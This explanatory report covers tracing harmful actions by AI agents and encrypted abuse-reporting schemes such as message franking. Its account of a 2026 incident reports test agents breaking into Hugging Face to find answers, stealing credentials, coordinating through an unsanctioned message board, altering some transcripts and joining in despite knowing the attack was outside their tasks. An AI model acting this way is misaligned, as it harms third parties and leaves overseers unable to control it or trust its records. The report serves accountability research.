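# Attributing harmful actions to AI agents while keeping communication confidential

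## What does it mean to attribute an action to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or using software, with little human supervision. People and companies use agents to shop, book travel, answer customers and write code. Each agent acts on behalf of someone, called its principal. Most agents depend on a model that a company, called the provider, runs on its own servers. Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent that took it, and to a person or organisation that is accountable for it.

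Suppose Maria asks a shopping agent to buy her a used camera. The agent finds one on an online marketplace and tells the seller, Tom, that it has paid the €400, giving a payment reference. It hasn't paid, but Tom sends the camera. He has the message and knows it was false, but he can't tell whether Maria asked for the lie, the agent made it up to get the task done, or a stranger hijacked the agent with instructions planted on a web page. According to *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's report on a closed workshop in Washington, login systems and server logs are of limited help because their designers assumed an identifiable human behind each action. The workshop's participants judged the ability to tell who is acting, and for whom, "deeply limited".

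Estimates of how often a seller like Tom meets an agent depend on which bots are counted. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put non-human traffic at more than half of the internet's total in 2026. They work for Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, gives Cloudflare's June figure as 57.5% of webpage requests. Both figures cover every kind of bot, including crawlers that index pages or collect training data. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted only AI assistants that drive a real browser for a person, and found that they made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November 2026. Packer's sample comes from a few dozen customers of a two-month-old detection service, so the figure is rough, though a firm that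 sells agent detection has little reason to understate it.

Agent traffic is growing fast from that small base. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) recorded a 27% rise in August alone. Shopping sites received 46% of the agent traffic that the firm saw. Agents mostly browsed, with 80% of their activity across all sites on product and search pages and 2.1% on checkout and payment pages. These figures count website visits and leave out email and private messages, the channel through which Tom lost his camera.

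### Four answers to "who did it?"

The narrowest answer names the instance: one particular run of an AI system for one user, roughly a single session. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, tie an instance to a user and a history of interaction, so Maria's camera session and the session in which she plans a holiday are two instances, even if the same model produces both. The difference matters because an attacker can hijack one session and leave the other alone. Existing labels are too coarse to show it. A user account separates Maria from other customers but lumps her own sessions together. An API token, the password-like string that a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that one service. A system card, in which a developer describes an AI system, covers every copy of the system at once. As for a name that an agent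 gives in its requests, any program can send the same name. (Agents that copy themselves or hand out parts of a job make even the instance a slippery unit.)

A second answer names the model and the provider that ran it, but the evidence for this is split between the marketplace and the provider. The marketplace can see the false message, the account that sent it and some network traffic. The provider can see the calls to its model, each tied to a session and a customer account, but not what the agent then did to Tom. As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?*, neither can link the message to a session using only its own records. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, exposed this gap. There may be few companies to ask. Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observed in October, according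 to Rijo (2026) in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. But several companies may be involved in running one agent, as when one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and sells it on to Maria. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware has no outside provider to ask.

Finding the session and the provider identifies an account, but not who the agent was acting for. Maria may have been buying the camera for her employer, or somebody else may have been using her login. The third answer therefore names the principal. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link from an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identity, and compares it to the Know Your Customer rules that make banks tie transactions to identifiable people. For contracts, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, already has a template for legislation, the Model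 Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attribution. If they have none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Maria could not avoid attribution merely by showing that she did not expect the outcome.

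Whether Maria owes Tom anything is a fourth question, which UNCITRAL deliberately separates from attribution. Attribution identifies the person "behind" an output, and other law decides what follows. For example, if the agent had offered €40,000 for the camera, the offer would still be attributed to Maria. But under one optional article, Tom could not hold her to it if she had no reason to expect such an offer and he knew, or ought to have known, that she didn't expect it.

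Outside contract law, the obstacles are different. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers suing the user for negligence under UK law, which requires foreseeable harm. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write the text and press send. It is much less clear that someone who asks for a camera can foresee a lie about payment, although that could change as people learn what agents tend to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper criticizes the technical standards through which agents connect and log in, because they can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it.

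*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity system for agents in China, argues that attribution gets its legal force from that last step. Without it, "one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant." The paper concedes that the defendant may be a straw principal, who is legally real but not the party actually responsible. Several parties may also share responsibility. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop wanted to spread it across the builders of agents, the firms that integrate them, the platforms and the users. They also saw value in deciding in advance who is responsible for which part, for example through strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

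### What encryption hides and what it leaves in view

Tom and the agent exchanged their messages through the marketplace. On an ordinary messaging service, every message passes through the platform, which can read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this. The sender's device scrambles the message before it leaves, and unscrambling it takes a secret key that stays on the recipient's device. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that outsiders should learn nothing about the content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. A thief who copies the platform's files, or a government that demands them, gets only scrambled text. But an agent is itself one end of the conversation, and a provider that runs its model can usually read what goes in and out.

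Encrypting a message's content does not hide that a conversation took place. Metadata is information about a message other than its content, such as who sent it to whom and when. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), on messages between agents, treats secrecy of content and secrecy of contacts as independent properties, so a system can keep content fully secret without keeping contacts secret at all. The network needs the destination to deliver a message, so the destination stays visible, along with the time, length and direction. Anyone who collects enough of this metadata can reconstruct who talks to whom, however good the encryption is. In Tom's case, the marketplace would know that Maria's account wrote to him at 14:02, that the message was short and that he replied within a minute, but not that the message mentioned a payment.

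That may be enough for an investigator to trace the action to Maria's account without opening any messages. It may also be enough to embarrass people who have harmed nobody. An observer who sees someone's agent contact a cancer clinic, a health insurer and a wig maker in one afternoon can probably guess that the person has cancer without reading the messages.

Proposals for tracing agents and messages also use terms from cryptography. A *digital signature* is a string that a signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone can check it with the signer's public key. If Maria's agent signs an offer of €400 and Tom alters it to €4,000, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

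A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The sender makes a short string from a message and a random number, then hands over the string, which hides the message but prevents the sender from changing it. The sender later opens the commitment by revealing the message and the random number. Tom and the agent could each commit to a price and swap strings before opening them, so that neither could change their price after seeing the other's.

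*Deniability*, nearly the opposite of a signature, means that nobody can prove to outsiders who wrote a message, not even the recipient. If Tom publishes the chat, readers have only his word that it is real, since he could have produced an identical transcript himself. This protects a journalist's source when a conversation leaks, but it also means that Tom, who really was cheated, can't use the chat to prove it.

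An *anonymity set* is the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, might each have taken an action. If Tom knows only that the message came from one of a shopping service's 50,000 customers, the set has 50,000 members. If he learns that the customer lives in Porto and was active at 14:02, the set might shrink to three.

### Missing the culprit and framing the innocent

An attempt to trace the message can identify nobody, or the wrong person. If it identifies nobody, Tom is left without a camera and has no one to claim against. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) call this a governance gap, since people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. If it identifies the wrong person, Maria gets the bill for something another customer's agent did. Arbel and colleagues warn of this when they argue that AIs must be distinguishable before the law can hold their principals to account.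 Someone can also cause this misattribution deliberately by forging or borrowing an identifier.

Honest error can also lead a provider to blame the wrong session, and the risk grows with the size of the search. Suppose a provider searches a million sessions for the one that lied to Tom, using a test that wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent sessions. The test would flag about a hundred innocent sessions and, at best, one guilty one. If the provider tests only the 2,000 sessions that were active in the minute before the message arrived, the expected number of false matches drops to 0.2. A stricter test would also reduce false matches, but it would usually miss more culprits. The Institute for Security and Technology workshop foresaw a growing role for attribution that yields probabilities instead of certainties. A court that receives such a probability would need to know how many sessions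 were searched.

### Looking up one action or watching everyone

False matches aside, people who use agents have reasons to keep their messages private. Maria has to tell her shopping agent the most she would pay, and Tom must not find that out. A manufacturer's purchasing agent works from supplier lists and target prices that are trade secrets. A patient's agent may describe symptoms to a clinic, and an activist's agent may help to organise a protest in a country that jails the organisers. Knodel and colleagues write that encryption protects journalists, dissidents and activists, as well as the family conversations of billions of people. They argue that this everyday use helps dissidents, because encryption doesn't single anyone out when everyone uses it. Hadfield and colleagues, who advocate identifiers for agents, also see the risk to privacy. They compare such an identifier to a passport,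 which links to records of where its holder went and what they did.

Targeted disclosure is meant to help Tom without exposing everyone else. It starts with a complaint about a particular action. Someone with the authority to do so checks the complaint, and whoever holds the relevant records looks up that action and discloses what the case requires. In Chocron and colleagues' proposal, the provider answers only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limits how many it accepts and logs each one for audit. Agents never have to display their owners' names while they work. Hadfield and colleagues would have a neutral third party hold the sensitive data and release some or all of it only through due process after an agent has caused harm.

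Mass surveillance means that some party can read or search everyone's messages at any time, whether or not anyone has complained. Whether access counts as mass surveillance depends much more on who may look, and on what grounds, than on how much data exists. But even a targeted lookup requires stored records. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps, for a limited time, a log of the inputs and outputs of every model call, linked to the account. Investigating Tom's complaint would mean reading a few lines of that log. The rest concerns people unconnected to the complaint, and it stays closed because of access rules that a company or a government can change.

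## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face traced?

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face was in Tom's position, on a far larger scale. On 16 July the company announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" but names no owner. The company knew that the intruder had reached several credentials (passwords and similar secrets), but it did not know who was running the agents or which model they used. The model might have been a hosted one whose safeguards someone had got around, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but could not name a suspect.

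On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. The company had been testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI was therefore both the provider and the principal, though nobody there had asked for a break-in. Identifying OpenAI did not settle its liability. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law.

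### Three matches

Accounts differ on when the two companies were first in contact about the attack. OpenAI's August technical report is the most detailed. It says that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI already had the records of its agents' work but did not know they were connected to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July. Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days* quotes Reuters as saying that the two companies did not discuss the breach until about 20 July. Reuters' sources may not have counted a routine customer query as a discussion of the breach.

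Just after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving an internal server. Staff linked the activity to the vulnerability test and began shutting the test down, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face. They also found that the agents had been storing files in somebody's account at an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1. The files preserved from that account included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI got in touch again, this time to have those credentials replaced.

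Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It then reported two further matches. Its investigators had found the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

The matching credentials are not conclusive, because two thieves can steal the same credential, and the agents had picked up some Hugging Face users' credentials from public pages where anybody might have found them. OpenAI's report says only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The hostname is not conclusive either, since it would also fit a stranger who had broken into OpenAI's server and attacked from there. The storage account is stronger evidence, because two sets of investigators, starting from different alarms, had arrived at the same customer's account at a third company. All three matches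 together are unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could then check its records of the test runs.

Tracing the attack involved some luck. On 20 July, OpenAI was warning another company about leaked credentials, and the reply happened to identify Hugging Face's attacker. Making the link took about a day from OpenAI's alert, but by then the intrusion had been over for a week.

### What each company could see alone

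When Hugging Face first announced the attack, it already had a log of more than 17,000 events but had not learned from it whose agents were responsible. Its later reconstruction, which Schneier quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine elsewhere on the internet that they had used as a base. It matched those logs against its own to work out what had happened. A victim without the outside logs would have had less evidence.

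OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, so the evidence may already have included a pointer to OpenAI on 16 July. If so, nobody had yet understood what it meant.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. This let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

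OpenAI's records contain details that Hugging Face's logs would not show. Hugging Face's reconstruction describes a single agent, while OpenAI describes many agents in separate test runs, with most of the activity coming from an unreleased research model and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's records are detailed enough to show that one GPT-5.6 agent created a repository on Hugging Face and that another read ten protected rows of a dataset. They also contain the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face would have needed to tell a reluctant agent from an eager one. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the incident with Redwood Research and found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and explained why they were joining in anyway.

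OpenAI had no sign that its agents had harmed Hugging Face. It had already missed chances to investigate further. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a run of the same vulnerability test, in which agents were misusing an internal server, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

After the announcement, Hugging Face still depended on OpenAI for the details. Delangue publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of their runs, and for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). OpenAI published a 37-page report and let METR and Redwood publish 91 pages of their own. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI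 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The records were hard to analyze. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the outside reviewers had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and that these agents sometimes missed evidence or confidently made mistakes. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined, although OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its own monitors use.

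Such an investigation can also involve bystanders. The machine that the agents used as a base was labelled CyberGym, the name of a published security benchmark. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July, which said that an unknown third party had set up the machine and given it that label. The correction also said that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running, had taken no part in OpenAI's test.

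### The agents' message board

The agents had been working together. OpenAI had given them access to an internal server that supplied software packages, and they began leaving each other notes on it. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By July the agents were using it to share tools, files and stolen credentials. When OpenAI's staff shut it down on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages.

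This makes it harder to say which agent did what. One agent might find a credential, a second post a technique and a third use both. Many of the test runs also shared a single login to the server, so investigators couldn't use it to tell the runs apart. The agents chose names, which they used to sign and address messages. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes how the agent that started the main board, PHASEONE10841, wrote up its progress and handed it to another agent with the same task and a larger remaining budget. The second agent went on to play a major part in coordinating the group. It also called itself PHASEONE, with a different ending, so an investigator who treated PHASEONE as one agent would have combined the actions of two instances.

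OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it says in its report that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". It saw the problem as agents on unrelated tasks cooperating through a channel that nobody had provided for that. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that this behaviour had started there. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

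Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged it. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now plans to train agents to be more robust to messages from unverified channels. It also plans to alert its incident responders when runs coordinate without authorisation.

OpenAI could investigate all this because the board was on its own server. It could also read the agents' reasoning across millions of runs without opening a customer's messages, since these were its own training and test runs. In Tom's case, by contrast, a provider that searched as freely for the agent that lied to him would be reading the conversations of Maria and everyone else who used the service. The Hugging Face case therefore shows a good deal about how to trace agents, but almost nothing about how to do so while keeping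 communication confidential.

### Earlier activity, found by outsiders

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face two months before the break-in. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that he found evidence of agents taking over two user accounts and sending oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers thought this looked like a search for a way in. They found no evidence that it had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack.

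OpenAI's August report had mentioned part of this, stating that on 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. The researchers said the probing appeared to go further than the report described. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

Two outside experts agreed that the activity came from OpenAI's agents. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said it matched their known behaviour "to a tee". Outsiders can therefore sometimes attribute an action without the operator's private records, but unlike the matches in July, this evidence rests on resemblance. In May, outsiders had no published account of these agents' behaviour to compare the activity with. Resemblance also becomes weaker evidence as more companies' agents do similar things.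 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

The May findings also show that an operator's records are of little use unless someone searches them for the right thing. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* that agents under test at OpenAI had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff only realised this after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. There may be other incidents that neither the operator nor an outsider has noticed, and we can't tell how many from the known cases.

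The attack was also unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI kept detailed logs, contacted Hugging Face, and publicly admitted responsibility within about a day of finding the link. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it had no customer to identify. If a criminal had misused a hosted model, which was one of Hugging Face's first guesses, the provider would have had to pick out one customer among many, who could then have denied everything or turned out to have used a false name. If the criminal had run an open-weight model, no company would have contacted Hugging Face as OpenAI did on 20 July.

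## How can a recipient prove what an encrypted message said?

Nobody is likely to contact Tom the way OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but he has the false message on his phone. If the marketplace can read its users' messages, its staff can look this one up. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the staff have only Tom's screenshot as evidence. Screenshots can be faked, so a marketplace that accepted them as proof would let any seller get any buyer banned.

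Message franking lets a recipient prove to a platform what an encrypted message said and who sent it. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for Secret Conversations, the encrypted mode of its Messenger app. In a talk listed in the University of Oxford's *Seminar series*, Facebook compared it to the franking of physical mail, where the carrier stamps the envelope without needing to open it. WhatsApp and Messenger both use franking today, according to *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging with Multiple Moderators* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026).

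### One message, step by step

Suppose Maria's agent writes to Tom, "I have paid the €400." Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes what happens next, with Facebook in the role that the marketplace has here.

The main tool is HMAC-SHA256, a function that turns a key and a text into a string of 256 bits. The same key and text always give the same string. Nobody can work out the string for a given text without the key, and even someone who has the key can't in practice find two texts that give the same string.

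*The sender commits.* The agent's messaging software picks a random 256-bit number N, called a nonce, and packs it together with the message to form M. It then computes a franking tag:

T = HMAC(N, M)

T is a cryptographic commitment, the sealed envelope described earlier, and N will later open it. The software encrypts M, with the nonce N inside, so that only Tom can read it. It then sends the encrypted text and T to the marketplace and destroys its other copies of N.

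*The platform stamps.* The marketplace can't read the message and learns nothing about it from T. But it does know that Maria's account is writing to Tom's account at 14:02. Facebook calls this information the context. Using a secret key K that it shares with nobody, the marketplace computes a reporting tag:

R = HMAC(K, T ‖ context)

The sign ‖ means the two strings are joined end to end. R ties this envelope to these two accounts and this time. Without the context, a troublemaker could send himself a threat from a second account and then accuse Maria of writing it. The marketplace passes the scrambled text, T and R on to Tom. Tom's phone stores the stamp in case of a complaint, so the marketplace doesn't need to keep one for every message.

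*The recipient checks.* Tom's app decrypts the message, finds N inside and computes HMAC(N, M). If the result differs from T, the app discards the message without showing it. If they match, the app displays the message and stores M, N, T, R and the context.

When Tom presses "report", his app sends the marketplace M, N, R and the context. The marketplace recomputes T from M and N, then uses K to check R. If Tom had changed €400 to €4,000, the recomputed T would be different and the original R would fail the check. He can't make a new R because he doesn't have K.

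| | Maria's agent | The marketplace | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Message, N, T | K | Nothing |
| While forwarding | Message | K, scrambled text, T, context, R | Nothing |
| After delivery | Message | K, and whatever metadata it keeps | Message, N, T, R, context |
| After a report | Message | K, message, N, T, R, context | Message, N, T, R, context |

The marketplace now knows that Maria's account sent Tom exactly these words at 14:02. It doesn't know who or what was responsible for the lie, because the report would look the same regardless. Facebook's guarantees also hold only if the software on both devices works as designed and neither device has malware.

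Only the marketplace can check the proof. If Tom took the same data to a court, the judge couldn't check R without K and would have to trust the marketplace. Facebook chose this design to keep messages deniable to outsiders.

Franking has to work with the app's other features, such as the option in Secret Conversations to make messages disappear. Both phones hide an expired message immediately but delete it slightly later, so the recipient still has time to report it.

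### Unreportable messages and false reports

Facebook's whitepaper argues informally that franking is secure. *Fast Message Franking*, by Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, credits Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart with the first formal treatment, published in 2017. The 2017 paper set two goals. *Sender binding* prevents a sender from getting a message to a recipient who then can't report it. *Receiver binding* prevents a recipient from reporting a message that nobody sent.

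Receiver binding has a short mathematical form. Write F(k, m) for the tag that a key k and a message m produce. The scheme is receiver binding if nobody with realistic computing power can find two different pairs, (k, m) and (k′, m′), for which

F(k, m) = F(k′, m′)

If Tom could find such pairs, he could take an envelope containing "I have paid the €400" and open it to show a death threat. In Facebook's scheme F is HMAC-SHA256, and the best general method of finding a match would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could manage.

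The app on Tom's phone provides sender binding because it displays a message only if the franking tag is correct. Any message he can read therefore has a tag that will also pass the marketplace's check.

The two goals protect different people, and a scheme can meet one while failing the other. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart proved that Facebook's main scheme meets both. But it needs three cryptographic passes over each message, while the fastest standard encryption methods need one. The extra time is negligible for a line of text but significant for a video, and Facebook used a faster method for attachments.

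### The invisible salamanders

To send a picture in a Secret Conversation, the sender's app encrypts it with a new key and uploads the encrypted file. The app then sends an ordinary franked message containing the key and a hash of the encrypted file, a short string that identifies it. Franking therefore protects the key and the hash directly, but it protects the picture only if the encrypted file can't be decrypted into any other picture.

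Facebook encrypted attachments with AES-GCM, a fast and very common method that doesn't have this property. A sender who chooses both keys can construct one encrypted file that decrypts to one picture under the first key and a different picture under the second. Both decryptions succeed, and neither shows any sign of the other.

In 2018 Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender could evade Facebook's system for reporting abusive messages. When a recipient reported an abusive picture, Facebook's software would treat it and a harmless version as duplicates of one file and pass on only the harmless version. The researchers named the missing picture an invisible salamander, because Facebook called messages in Secret Conversations "salamanders". They told Facebook before publishing, and Facebook changed its servers and paid them a bounty. The researchers describe the fix as ad hoc because it consists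 of handling duplicates more carefully.

The attack broke sender binding because the recipient saw a picture that he couldn't report. It apparently didn't let anyone frame a sender, but the weakness it exploited looks more like a failure of receiver binding, since one encrypted file had two valid decryptions. Facebook's designers had relied on AES-GCM for a guarantee it wasn't meant to give.

Committing encryption provides that guarantee. The encrypted message comes with a short tag that fixes both the key and the content, so a second key fails instead of revealing a second picture. Dodis and colleagues wanted a version fast enough for large files. They first proved that no scheme can be shown to be receiver binding if it makes only one call to a standard block cipher for each block of the message and uses a small fixed set of keys. AES-GCM is fast because it works in roughly this way, so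 a minor adjustment to it wouldn't have been enough.

One scheme uses a hash function, because finding two inputs with the same output is already infeasible. SHA-256 processes a text block by block and carries an intermediate value from each block to the next. The scheme mixes the secret key into every block and uses the intermediate values to scramble the message. The last value serves as the tag, so one pass both encrypts the message and commits to it. For a message of *m* blocks of 256 bits, the scheme takes at most *m* + 4 steps of SHA-256. A one-megabyte picture has 31,250 blocks, so the four extra steps add almost no computing time.

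### When the platform doesn't know the sender

Facebook's stamp depends on the platform knowing who is writing to whom. Some services try to avoid knowing this. Signal's sealed sender feature, for example, hides the sender's identity from Signal's own servers. A stamp from those servers would record that someone sent Tom this message, but not who.

A sender's name inside an encrypted message doesn't prove who sent it. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) points out that a stranger could put Maria's name there. Requiring an ordinary digital signature would prevent this, but anyone could check the signature, so a leaked message would become permanent public proof of what Maria wrote.

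The solution builds on designated-verifier signatures, which only one chosen person can check. Maria's software signs the message so that only the moderator can verify it. Tom can't check the signature himself, so a dishonest sender could attach a useless one. The software therefore adds a proof, addressed to Tom, that the moderator will accept the signature. Nobody besides Tom and the moderator can tell whether the message was forged.

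Tyagi and colleagues also worked out how much deniability such a scheme can offer by considering who could forge a message and whom the forgery would fool. Outsiders should be unable to tell a real message from a forgery, even if Tom's key or the moderator's key leaks. But Tom must not be able to fool the moderator, because then he could frame Maria. Maria therefore can't have deniability towards the moderator if the moderator is to hold her accountable.

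*Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) describes a more efficient approach. Each user logs in to the moderator in advance and collects tokens. A token contains the user's identity in a form only the moderator can read, and the user's software attaches one to each message. If Tom reports the message, the moderator reads the token and learns who sent it. Boston University's *How is harmful content reported in end-to-end encrypted systems?* explains that this preserves deniability because the moderator makes the tokens, so it can't use one to convince anyone else that a message is real. Hecate also limits the damage a stolen key can do to messages sent before or after the theft, and it can identify the original source of a forwarded message.

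Both schemes work with almost any messaging system, but this flexibility makes them slower than two later schemes, which each rely on the structure of a particular kind of service. *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing* (Eskandarian, 2024) covers services that split each message into random-looking pieces and give one piece to each of several servers. No server can read the message alone, and the servers shuffle messages together so that none of them can link a sender to a recipient. The servers still know who sent the pieces before the shuffle, so one server, acting as moderator, stamps hashes of all the pieces together with the sender's identity. The recipient's app later reassembles the message and receives the stamp with it.

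*Onion Franking* (Gregoire, Pierce and Eskandarian, 2025) does the same for services that wrap a message in layers of encryption and pass it through a chain of servers, each of which removes one layer. The first server stamps the message because it can identify the sender. Later servers could trace the message along the chain if the stamp stayed the same, so each server makes the stamp look new by combining it with a different string of random bits. The recipient's app then removes all the random bits.

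The researchers timed the schemes on one desktop processor, using 100-byte messages. They used two servers for schemes that need more than one. The times are in microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Scheme | Sending | Reading | Checking a report | Extra data in a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style franking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 128 bytes |
| Asymmetric franking | 233.1 | 225.1 | 225.2 | 489 bytes |
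| Hecate | 16.2 | 100.1 | 101.8 | 380 bytes |
| Secret-sharing scheme | 8.6 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 144 bytes |
| Onion franking, optimised | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 96 bytes |

Hecate needs another 28.6 microseconds to make each token, plus an exchange with the moderator before the user can send anything. Still, even the slowest scheme takes about a quarter of a millisecond, which no user would notice. Message size may matter more. With two servers, the general version of onion franking adds 542 bytes to each outgoing message, compared with 92 for Facebook's method, although the researchers describe ways to reduce the 542.

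Franking can require a lot of extra computing in some services where the servers maintain a long list of slots and hide which slot a sender has written to. Eskandarian estimates that it adds 0.75 microseconds per slot for every message. The delay would be unnoticeable for a class of 30 students, but with a million slots each message would need about three-quarters of a second of extra computing. He recommends the method only for small groups in that setting.

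Nearly all of these schemes rely on the delivery server to stamp messages correctly. Tom's app can check the franking tag but not the reporting tag, because it doesn't have K. If an intruder took over the server and issued invalid stamps, Tom would find out only when the marketplace rejected his report. Asymmetric franking avoids this because the moderator plays no part in delivery. Gregoire and colleagues offer two remedies for the other schemes. In one, the server attaches a mathematical proof that each stamp is valid, which takes it about 208 microseconds. In the other, every real message travels with several dummy commitments, and the recipient's app immediately reports the dummies as a test. The server can't distinguish the real commitment from the dummies, so if there are two dummies and it spoils one of the three stamps at random, the test catches it two times out of three.

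A moderator who is independent of the platform also needs a way to enforce decisions. *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian, 2026) describes a system in which users hold credentials that the moderator can revoke without involving the platform. It also cuts the moderator's computation for checking an asymmetric report to a sixth, and the data needed to a seventh.

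### Proving a conversation

Proving what one message said is often not enough. Suppose the agent had never mentioned €400, and Tom's complaint rested on the agent answering "Yes" when he asked "Have you paid?" Ordinary franking can prove that the agent's account sent the word "Yes", but the agent may have been answering a different question, such as "Have you read the description?", that Tom left out of his report.

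Timestamps don't always show which question a reply answers. If Tom asked about payment at 14:01:58 and the "Yes" left at 14:02:00, the agent may have been answering the earlier question before the later one arrived. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) presents a method for proving the order of messages as well as their content. An earlier proposal, by Chen and Fischlin, had each user's app report which messages it had received. An app could report this falsely, so Namavari and Ristenpart have the platform keep track instead.

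For each conversation, the platform keeps four counters, which track how many messages each side has sent and received. Whenever a message leaves or arrives, the platform updates a counter and stamps the current values together with the commitment to the message, without reading the message itself.

Suppose Tom has sent both questions. If both reached the agent before it replied, the stamp on "Yes" shows that the agent's side had received two messages, which supports Tom's complaint. If the question about payment was still on its way, the stamp shows only one, so the agent can't have been answering that question.

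The counters also reveal gaps. If Tom reports only "Have you paid?" and "Yes", the stamp shows that the question was his second message, so the moderator knows that he left one out but doesn't learn its contents. Tom can therefore choose what to disclose, but he can't pretend that an excerpt is the whole conversation. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that this holds even if both sides work together to deceive the moderator.

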